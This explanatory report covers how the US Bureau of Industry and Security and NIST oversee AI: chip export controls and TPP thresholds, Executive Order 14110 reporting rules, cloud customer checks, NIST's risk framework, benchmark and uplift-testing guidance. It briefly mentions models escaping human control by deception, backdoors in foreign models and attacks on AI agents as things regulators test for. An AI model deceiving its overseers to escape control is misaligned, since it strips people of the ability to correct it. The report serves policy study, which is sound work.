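# The Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in US AI oversight since 2023

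## What the two agencies are and what the law lets them do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are agencies of the US Department of Commerce. Since 2023 they have done much of the federal government's oversight of artificial intelligence (AI). BIS administers export controls. It decides which civilian and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology need a license before they leave the country, and it can refuse the license. NIST works on measurement and writes standards. It tests AI models and publishes guidance about them, but companies don't have to follow the guidance or submit their models for testing. Each agency has its own under secretary, who reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

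### NIST

Congress founded NIST in March 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. It has about 3,400 employees and is headquartered in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Most of its work has little to do with politics. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time and sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their results. NIST took up AI as another thing to measure, and it began testing companies' face recognition software in 2000. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page on AI, describes the work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and best practices, none of which involves giving orders.

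The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave NIST its largest AI task, writing a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, and specified that the framework be voluntary. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Other bodies can make NIST's documents binding. The Secretary of Commerce can require federal agencies to follow its computer security standards, and a buyer can write them into a contract. NIST itself cannot demand a model from a developer, fine a company or delay a release.

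The same limits apply to NIST's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and US developers can legally refuse to work with it. According to the center's own description, its job is to reach "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

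That center has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff. It has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026, though its news list still includes a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model from June 2026.

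The third name follows from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order's official text, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set. That definition includes spam filters, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect beyond that of any human. The definition comes from the same 2020 act that directed NIST to write its risk framework.

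The order changed the government's terminology but not the law. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Agencies have since used the new term inconsistently. NASA put it in the title of a 2024 explainer, *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), while Giella found the old and new terms side by side on State and Energy department pages. BIS adopted "SI" in a footnote to a November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, but the rule's contact for technical questions is the director of the bureau's "AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division".

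### BIS and its statute

BIS is much smaller than NIST, with 587 employees in 2024. The Commerce Department created it in October 1987 as the Bureau of Export Administration to combine scattered enforcement work. The department renamed it in April 2002.

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes the president to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and for seventeen years presidents used emergency powers to keep the system running. BIS exercises its authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most goods of US origin, foreign goods that contain controlled US parts, and some foreign goods made with US tools or designs. Because of that last category, a chip made in Taiwan can need a US license. A willful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison.

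ECRA also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires other agencies to publish a proposal and hear comments before a rule takes effect. BIS often issues "interim final rules," which take effect before it collects comments. This makes the bureau unusually fast for a regulator, but outside experts may first see a rule on the day it applies to them.

Before the chip rules of October 2022, the bureau had regulated AI only in limited ways. In October 2019 it restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies, including the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2020 it began requiring export licenses for a narrow class of software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images.

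### How a license application works

A US company that wants to sell a server containing AI chips to a customer abroad must first classify it. The Commerce Control List gives every controlled item an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list is labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license. An exporter who is unsure of the classification can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

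Whether an item needs a license depends on its destination as well as its classification. The same chip may need a license for export to China but not to Germany. For AI chips, the most important grouping is Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

Who will receive the server also matters. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people subject to special license requirements. It first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). ("Diversion" means moving a lawfully exported item to a user or place that would have needed a license.) The grounds for listing now include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters may still apply for a license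 to supply a listed party, but the usual policy is a presumption of denial. A committee of officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments, chaired by a Commerce employee, decides who goes on the list.

Under an end-use control, an export can require a license because of what the buyer will do with the item, even if the buyer is unlisted and in a friendly country. The standard example, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, is that exporters need a license for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if they know it will be used to make chemical or biological weapons. The control depends heavily on what the exporter knows, and exporters often know little about what happens after delivery.

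The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can remove doubt about whether a license is required by notifying the people affected. Section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), one of the provisions on chips and supercomputers, lets it do so "either individually by specific notice or through amendment to the EAR". An individual notice, called an is-informed letter, binds one company for the transactions it describes, without a published rule. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received one in August 2022 that covered its two best data center chips, six weeks before BIS issued a rule for the whole industry.

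An export can also happen inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, that counts as an export to China. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

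If the server does need a license, the company applies through the bureau's electronic system and a clock starts. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, sets a limit of 90 days for a decision or a referral to the president. The limits for the separate steps add up to exactly that:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application, then decides it or refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
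| Defense, Energy and State recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| That committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| The board, under the Secretary of Commerce, votes | 11 | 85 |
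| A dissenting agency may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The actual time can be much longer because the clock stops while BIS checks on a foreign buyer, waits for assurances from another government or negotiates conditions with the applicant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the 14 days for the first dispute as an average, but the regulation makes them a limit.

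The departments come to the review with different concerns: Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at those matters and several more, including human rights under the heading of "crime control". A department that recommends denial has to cite a legal basis. One that stays silent for 30 days counts as having no objection, so a department short of staff can lose its say by default. (The regulation still reserves a place for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999.)

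When BIS intends to deny a license application, it tells the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and describes any changes that might lead to approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. BIS can also revoke any license it has granted, in whole or in part, without notice.

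NIST is not part of this sequence. BIS may consult any agency about an application, so it can ask NIST's testing center what a chip or model can do, but the procedure does not require it to.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued on October 7, made BIS central to AI policy. It required licenses for advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making equipment bound for China. It also added end-use controls on supercomputers and chip production, extended US controls to more foreign-made goods involving 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, and warned Americans that they would need a license to help certain Chinese chip factories. BIS later applied the same controls to Macau because goods might travel on from there to the mainland, as the Bureau of Industry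 and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections, left the arithmetic nearly untouched and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test and extended controls to some forty more countries to hinder diversion. A legal summary on Mondaq also highlights a new "performance density" standard, a new license exception and the addition of 13 organizations to the Entity List.

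The 2023 rule rests on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets normally count both already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

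Nvidia's H100, in its fastest version, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800

At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations as at 16, on numbers half as long, so the product is the same. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's score from depending on which precision is quoted. The operations figure has to be the one for "dense" calculations. Data sheets often feature a number twice as high, which applies only if the chip can skip half the work because the values are zero.

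In 2023 BIS set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP was more than three times that. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from getting around the main threshold by wiring together many small chips, each under 4,800 but just as powerful for its size.

Anyone with a data sheet and a calculator can check whether a chip exceeds the export control threshold. That is a large part of why export controls suit chips. BIS needs technical knowledge mostly to choose the right quantity to measure, though the A800 showed that even this is easy to get wrong. A trained AI model comes with no such number. People find out whether it can help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen more dangerous by testing it, often over weeks and with the developer's cooperation. Within the Commerce Department,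 this testing is the job of NIST, which cannot forbid anything, while BIS can forbid a great deal and has no duty to consult NIST first. The question of what follows from this division came up eight times between October 2023 and December 2026.

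## The 2023 executive order: reports to one agency, guidelines from the other

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set both agencies to work on the same AI models. The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directs NIST in section 4.1 to write guidelines and build tests. Section 4.2 directs the Secretary of Commerce to collect mandatory reports from the companies that train the largest models. Section 4.2 doesn't mention BIS, but it relies on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A 2012 executive order had delegated that act's information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them on to BIS.

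NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework and a companion to its secure software development framework. By then it also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write guidelines for "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers to find ways to make a model misbehave.

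Commerce had 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Biden's order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

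These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model weights, how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". NIST would design the tests, the companies would run them, and Commerce would receive the results. But Commerce's deadline came six months before NIST's. Until NIST's guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not let Commerce delay or forbid a model, even if the results were alarming.

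### The thresholds in chips and days

A company can't tell in advance whether a model will be good at cyberattacks, but it can calculate how much computing power training will use, so the order based its reporting duty on that. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and total computing power, if its machines were in one data center and had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second.

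To see what 10^26 operations means, take a developer with 20,000 H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that peak:

20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (7.9 × 10^18) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

That is nearly five months on a very expensive cluster. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster would pass it in three and a half hours. A hundred H100s would take about 29 days, which puts the threshold within reach of a small company or a well-funded university laboratory.

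The cluster threshold uses peak speed, so utilization drops out:

10^20 ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 101,000 chips

The developer with 20,000 chips would therefore have to report its training run but not its cluster. The figure of 101,000 chips depends on how operations are counted. At the H100's 8-bit speed, about 51,000 chips make a reportable cluster, and with the doubled data-sheet figure, about 25,000 are enough. The order set its threshold in operations without the bit-length adjustment used in the export rules, so the number of chips needed can vary fourfold.

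The 10^26-operation threshold was useful for deciding which companies to question, because a company could calculate the figure from its own plans before training began. But neither threshold measured danger, since an inefficient developer could exceed 10^26 operations with a model worse than one a skilled developer trained below that limit. The order also required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

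### The BIS reporting proposal

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It did not publish a proposed rule to make reporting routine until September 11 (Federal Register, 2024), and it gave the public 30 days to comment.

The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers counted as companies. The proposal required each of them to notify BIS by email if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. Notices were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15.

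A company that planned to start a large training run on June 1, for example, would have to include it in its January notice, which covered plans up to mid-July. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. Once the company had no more large runs or new clusters to report, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

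The questions had to cover the topics in the order. BIS would ask what training activities were under way or planned and what physical and computer security protected them. It would ask who owned and possessed the model weights and how the company protected them. It would also ask for red-team results and what the company had done in response. A catch-all provision let BIS ask about anything else that affected a model's safety and reliability or national security.

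The reporting schedule was poorly suited to safety results. In the example above, the company would answer its first questions in February or March, months before it had a model to test. The regulation's text requires notices for training runs and clusters, with no separate trigger for a finished test. In its explanation of the rule, BIS indicated that companies would also report updates to their earlier answers, which would have covered later results, but the regulation itself is less clear about this.

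BIS also adjusted the thresholds. It specified that speeds should exclude the doubled "sparsity" figure and that a multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. This removed some of the ambiguity in the order, but BIS still didn't specify the numerical precision. It raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. It left out models trained on biological data, which it planned to cover in a separate survey.

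BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It said the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the work to take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. These numbers are small for a federal regulation, and including the biological models would have made them larger.

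### Could BIS have judged the safety results?

BIS was well placed to use some of the answers because its export control work deals with similar facts, such as the number of operations in a training run, the size and location of a computing cluster, and who owns a model's weights. It could have checked some of these answers against what it knew about chip sales.

Red-team results are harder to use. If a company reports that its model gave novices no significant help in making a pathogen, a reader can't judge that result without knowing how skilled the testers were, how long they worked, whether they had switched off the model's safeguards, and how well a similar group did with only a search engine. A weak test of an unsafe model can produce the same result. BIS had the legal power to make companies answer these questions, but it lacked staff who ran such tests themselves and would know which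 answers to distrust.

The proposal came from the bureau's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which surveys industries that matter to defense. The bureau says in the Federal Register that most of its surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production. That experience helps in judging whether the country can make enough of something, but it doesn't help much in interpreting the results of a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

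NIST's guidelines were supposed to make companies' test results at least comparable by giving them a common method. BIS's proposal repeated the reporting duty almost word for word but left out the phrase about NIST's guidance. It asked only for results of "relevant" red-team testing, and companies would have decided what was relevant. BIS may have left the phrase out because NIST's guidance was still developing, but it would then have received results from companies' own tests, conducted using different methods.

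Judging the results was arguably not the bureau's job, since the order required companies to report to "the Federal Government" and other agencies had relevant knowledge. NIST was setting up its AI Safety Institute, and the order told the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats. BIS could have collected the reports and passed them on, which would probably have been the best way to run the system, but its proposal describes no such arrangement and does not mention NIST. The proposal also sets no level at which a result would count as bad. BIS wrote only that the information would help the government decide whether to invest in the defense industry or make sure that safeguards were in place.

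### Does the Defense Production Act reach this far?

Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that the government could get industry to produce what the military needed. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported that companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose their training activities and safety tests under this 73-year-old law. Whether requiring those disclosures was a proper use of the act is a serious legal question.

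Ashley Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that the Defense Production Act was not a proper basis for the order's reporting duties. She concedes that the act's wording on information is broad, since it lets the president demand reports from "any person" as he thinks necessary. But he may do so only to enforce or administer the act, which exists to secure the supply of goods and services for national defense. Presidents have used it for military equipment, the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and ventilators and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case the country needed more of something tangible, whereas AI, she points out, was not in short supply. In her view, the reporting duties looked like preparation for future regulation, which Congress had not authorized.

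She adds that a court might apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find sweeping powers in old or general statutes when the economic or political stakes are very large. She also cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court decision on a different statute, for the principle that a president must show a clear connection between an order and the purposes of the law it relies on.

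BIS made its own case for the reports in its September 2024 proposal. The Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to gather information for "industry studies" of whether US industry can support the national defense. The bureau argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive, so the government has to know who is building those models. It said the government also has to know whether the models are reliable, because the military can't use a system that fails unpredictably, and whether they are secure, because an enemy could sabotage or manipulate them. The bureau added that the government has to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

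This answers much of the objection. An industry study doesn't require a shortage, and can be done partly to find out whether one exists. Some of Mehra's criticism also doesn't apply to section 4.2. She faults the order for relying on vague concerns about discrimination, labeling and lost jobs, but the passages she quotes come from its opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2's stated purpose is to ensure the availability of safe and reliable AI, including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The major questions argument is hard to reconcile with an estimate of fifteen companies and 5,000 hours, although Mehra expected the true costs to be higher and a court might have given more weight to the political stakes.

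BIS had a weaker justification for asking about tests for dangerous capabilities. Whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen is an important question, but it is only loosely related to whether US industry can equip the armed forces. BIS connected the two by writing that the answers might show a need for investment in the defense industry, which seems strained. It could have made a better argument from the second sentence of the act's definition of national defense, which Mehra quotes and BIS left out. That sentence includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which fits tests of whether a model can attack a power grid fairly well.

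Mehra herself expected courts to defer to a narrower order that required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. The dispute was therefore partly about how many questions the government asked and how it justified them. No court decided the dispute before the 2023 order ended.

### Identifying cloud customers

Reports from US developers would not cover foreign companies, which can train models on rented American machines without importing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, that US cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report the largest training runs.

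Most of the plan predated Biden's order. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told Commerce to make cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities. It was a response to hackers who rented American servers, used them to attack American targets and moved on before investigators arrived. Biden's order added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the president's emergency economic powers, so the dispute over the Defense Production Act did not affect this proposal.

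Each provider would need a written "customer identification program". Providers would have to collect every customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. If a customer was a company, they would also have to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. They would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify each year that they had updated their programs. They could sell through foreign resellers only if those resellers ran similar programs. BIS asked for comments on whether a reference to NIST's digital identity guidelines would help.

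A provider that knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity would have 15 days to tell Commerce. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's security practices, and any breach in the previous four years that had exposed model weights. Foreign resellers would report to their US provider, which would have to forward the report within 30 days of the transaction.

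The order's default test for a "large" model was harder to meet for foreign customers than for US developers. A foreign customer's training run had to exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign company that rented 20,000 H100s for 146 days would have met the first condition but not the second, so its provider would have had nothing to report. Commerce could change the conditions by publishing an interpretation, and would have needed to do so to get reports on such runs.

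Unlike the developer reporting requirement, the proposal also included a power to forbid. The Secretary could ban or restrict accounts after finding that a foreign person, or a significant number of people in a foreign country, were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Willful violations of the rule could bring penalties of up to $1 million in fines and 20 years in prison.

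BIS knew less about this industry than about chipmakers. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure came from a study of the main providers. For the upper figure, BIS added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers in a census category, though it acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell cloud services. In *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the law firm Gibson Dunn described the Commerce office responsible for the rule as "nascent" until recently, with little enforcement activity.

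### What survived the rescission

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation is item (ggg) in a list in Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Another order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), required White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

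The developer reports ended when the order was revoked. BIS had not finalized its proposal by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, and it does not appear to have done so afterward. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that delegated its powers. BIS could in principle have sent AI developers another survey for as long as Congress kept the act in force, but it was no longer under instruction to do so.

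Only one of the two executive orders behind the cloud proposal remained in force. A presidential notice of March 2025 on GovInfo, the government's document service, still lists Trump's 2021 order among the measures against malicious cyber activity and marks Biden's as revoked. Commerce could therefore still have required providers to verify foreign customers, but the duty to report training runs had rested on Biden's order alone. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the whole rule as a proposal in March 2025.

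The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, although developers now take part voluntarily. NIST's work under that earlier order fared better than the bureau's. Its AI Safety Institute stayed open, and companies could still use its guidelines because these had never depended on a legal duty to report.

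## Voluntary standards: from the risk framework to guidance on testing

NIST's voluntary AI guidance starts from the AI Risk Management Framework, a method any organization can use to find and handle the ways its AI systems might cause harm. Much of what NIST has published since adapts the framework to particular kinds of AI or addresses how to test a model, which the framework covered in little detail.

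### The framework and its four functions

For example, a hospital might want to buy software that reads chest X-rays. Under the Govern function, it decides who is responsible for the software, who can switch it off and how staff report problems. Under Map, it writes down what the software is for, which patients it will serve and what could go wrong for them. Under Measure, it tests the software, ideally on its own patients' scans, and checks whether it misses disease more often in some groups than in others. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead, what limits to set and what to do when the software fails. Govern applies throughout the other three functions, which NIST expects the hospital to repeat as the software and the patients change.

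NIST divides the four functions into 72 numbered outcomes. Many are about paperwork and responsibilities, such as understanding and documenting the laws that apply. The framework sets no pass mark, and each organization decides how much risk it will accept, so two hospitals could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same software. NIST comes closest to a prohibition when it advises organizations to stop developing or using a system that poses catastrophic risks or is already doing severe harm, until the risks can be controlled.

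The framework took eighteen months to write. NIST asked the public for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and two drafts in 2022, and released the final text on January 26, 2023. It develops most of its guidance in a similar way, posting a draft, taking comments from anyone until a deadline, and revising the text, sometimes for a second round of comments. NIST also draws on workshops. More than 400 people attended one on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the findings point to an update of its guidelines on responding to cyberattacks. NIST also prepares "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies can develop further. In 2025 it took comments on an outline of one about AI testing, which it meant to fit with existing international standards.

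NIST also takes instructions from the White House. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The instruction on diversity affects a whole category of outcomes under Govern, on the diversity of the people who make decisions about AI risk. The plan doesn't tell NIST to remove references to bias, and the administration had less room to do so because the 2020 act that ordered the framework requires NIST to define terms including fairness and bias. The hospital's check for missed disease in different groups could therefore stay. NIST has meanwhile kept adding to the framework, and lists a concept note for a version for critical infrastructure.

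### Guidance for general-purpose models

The Map function is much harder to carry out for a chatbot than for a hospital's X-ray software, because the chatbot's developer doesn't know what people will use it for. NIST addressed this problem with its generative AI profile, one of four publications it released on July 26, 2024 (NIST, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That was the executive order's deadline, and Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, called the release "down-to-the-wire".

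NIST wrote the profile for use across industries. It covers twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods ("confabulation"), copyright infringement, abusive images, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to one of the framework's numbered outcomes. A developer worried about confabulation can look up what to test before release and what to monitor afterward. But the profile covers so much that a small company gets little help in deciding what to do first.

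AI 800-1, which NIST's testing center first issued as a draft on the same day, is narrower and deals with people who deliberately use a foundation model to do harm. The center advises developers to estimate, before building a model, what a malicious user could do with it, and to protect the weights from theft in proportion to the danger. It also advises them to test the model, delay its release until the risk is under control, and watch for misuse afterward. The center published a second draft in January 2025, days before Biden left office, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) set March 15 as the deadline for comments. The center's later announcements include no final version.

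The second draft gave more weight to "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine, a textbook or another model. The idea is sensible, but it makes the developer's job harder. Besides showing that a model can explain how to culture a virus, the developer now has to find out how well people would do without the model.

### Benchmarks and their statistics

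The easiest way to test a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score. CAISI issued draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate models, and it follows their work from choosing an objective and a benchmark, through running the test, to analyzing and reporting the results. The practices draw on CAISI's own evaluations with US developers. CAISI said that benchmarks can't meet every objective and asked readers when other kinds of tests are more useful.

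Small choices in running a benchmark can change the score enormously. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking exercise on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts any success, the chance of success is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89%

An evaluator could honestly report either 20% or 89%. The lower figure might suit a buyer who needs dependable work, while the higher one is more relevant to security, since an attacker can usually try again. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which measure the evaluator used.

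Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a related criticism. Researchers who study the reliability of AI agents told CAISI that accuracy alone is not enough. If one agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and another fails at random a tenth of the time, both score 90%. But only the first fails predictably, so its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

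Another publication, AI 800-3, concerns the uncertainty in benchmark scores. A benchmark's questions are only a sample of those that could have been asked, and they differ in difficulty. To account for this, NIST applied generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. In many cases, these statistical models gave more precise estimates of the uncertainty than current techniques do. This matters when a buyer is comparing two models whose scores are a point or two apart, and Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that buyers do use benchmark scores.

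In August 2026, NIST opened for comment a draft called AI 200-2, intended for organizations whose needs no standard test meets. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method for these organizations to design their own assessments, in which an AI system goes through a series of "events". NIST calls such an assessment a "TEVV-Athlon", after its abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

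In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which includes other governments' testers, published its own advice on automated evaluations and linked to the draft benchmark guidance, AI 800-2.

### Standards for agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as sending email or buying things, often with its user's passwords. If an agent logs in to a bank, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do, which a benchmark score can't show. In February 2026 NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative so that agents could work securely and interoperate. NIST (2026) said in a webinar that by April the initiative's projects included ways to identify software agents and authorize what they do.

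In a keynote for an ANSI summit, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. NIST's security work on agents is further along because it can build on older material. NIST has been writing "overlays", which adapt its existing catalog of security controls to AI, and Executive Gov reported that the planned cases include single agents and groups of agents. In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning systems that focuses on agents, with comments due by December 18. Federal agencies already have to use the control catalog, so the overlays could become binding on them fairly easily.

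### Measuring uplift

To estimate the marginal risk in AI 800-1, a developer needs to measure "uplift", how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A benchmark can't measure this because it tests the model by itself. A model could answer every question about virology and add little if a determined novice could find the same answers in a library. A model with a lower score could be more dangerous if it is good at working out why an experiment keeps failing.

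On November 24, 2026, CAISSI requested comments on SP 2400-801, a first draft of guidance on evaluating uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives February 22, 2027 as the deadline for comments, so the recommendations may still change. Uplift can also be a benefit. In March, NIST (2026) announced a research collaboration that would inform standards for measuring, among other things, how much AI raises workers' productivity.

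Evaluators usually measure uplift with a randomized controlled trial, the method medicine uses to test drugs. To test whether a model helps people with no laboratory training carry out a difficult biological procedure, for example, they choose a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. Before starting, they write down what will count as success and how they will analyze the results, so that they can't later pick whichever measure gives the result they want.

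They recruit 100 volunteers and assign them at random to two groups of 50, which makes it likely that talent and motivation are spread evenly between the groups. Everyone gets the same equipment and time, and ordinary internet access. Only the treatment group gets the model, along with some training in how to use it, since otherwise the trial may measure unfamiliarity with chatbots. The volunteers will know which group they are in, but the people who grade their work should not.

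Say that 10 of the 50 people in the control group succeed, and 18 of the 50 with the model:

Uplift = 36% − 20% = 16 percentage points

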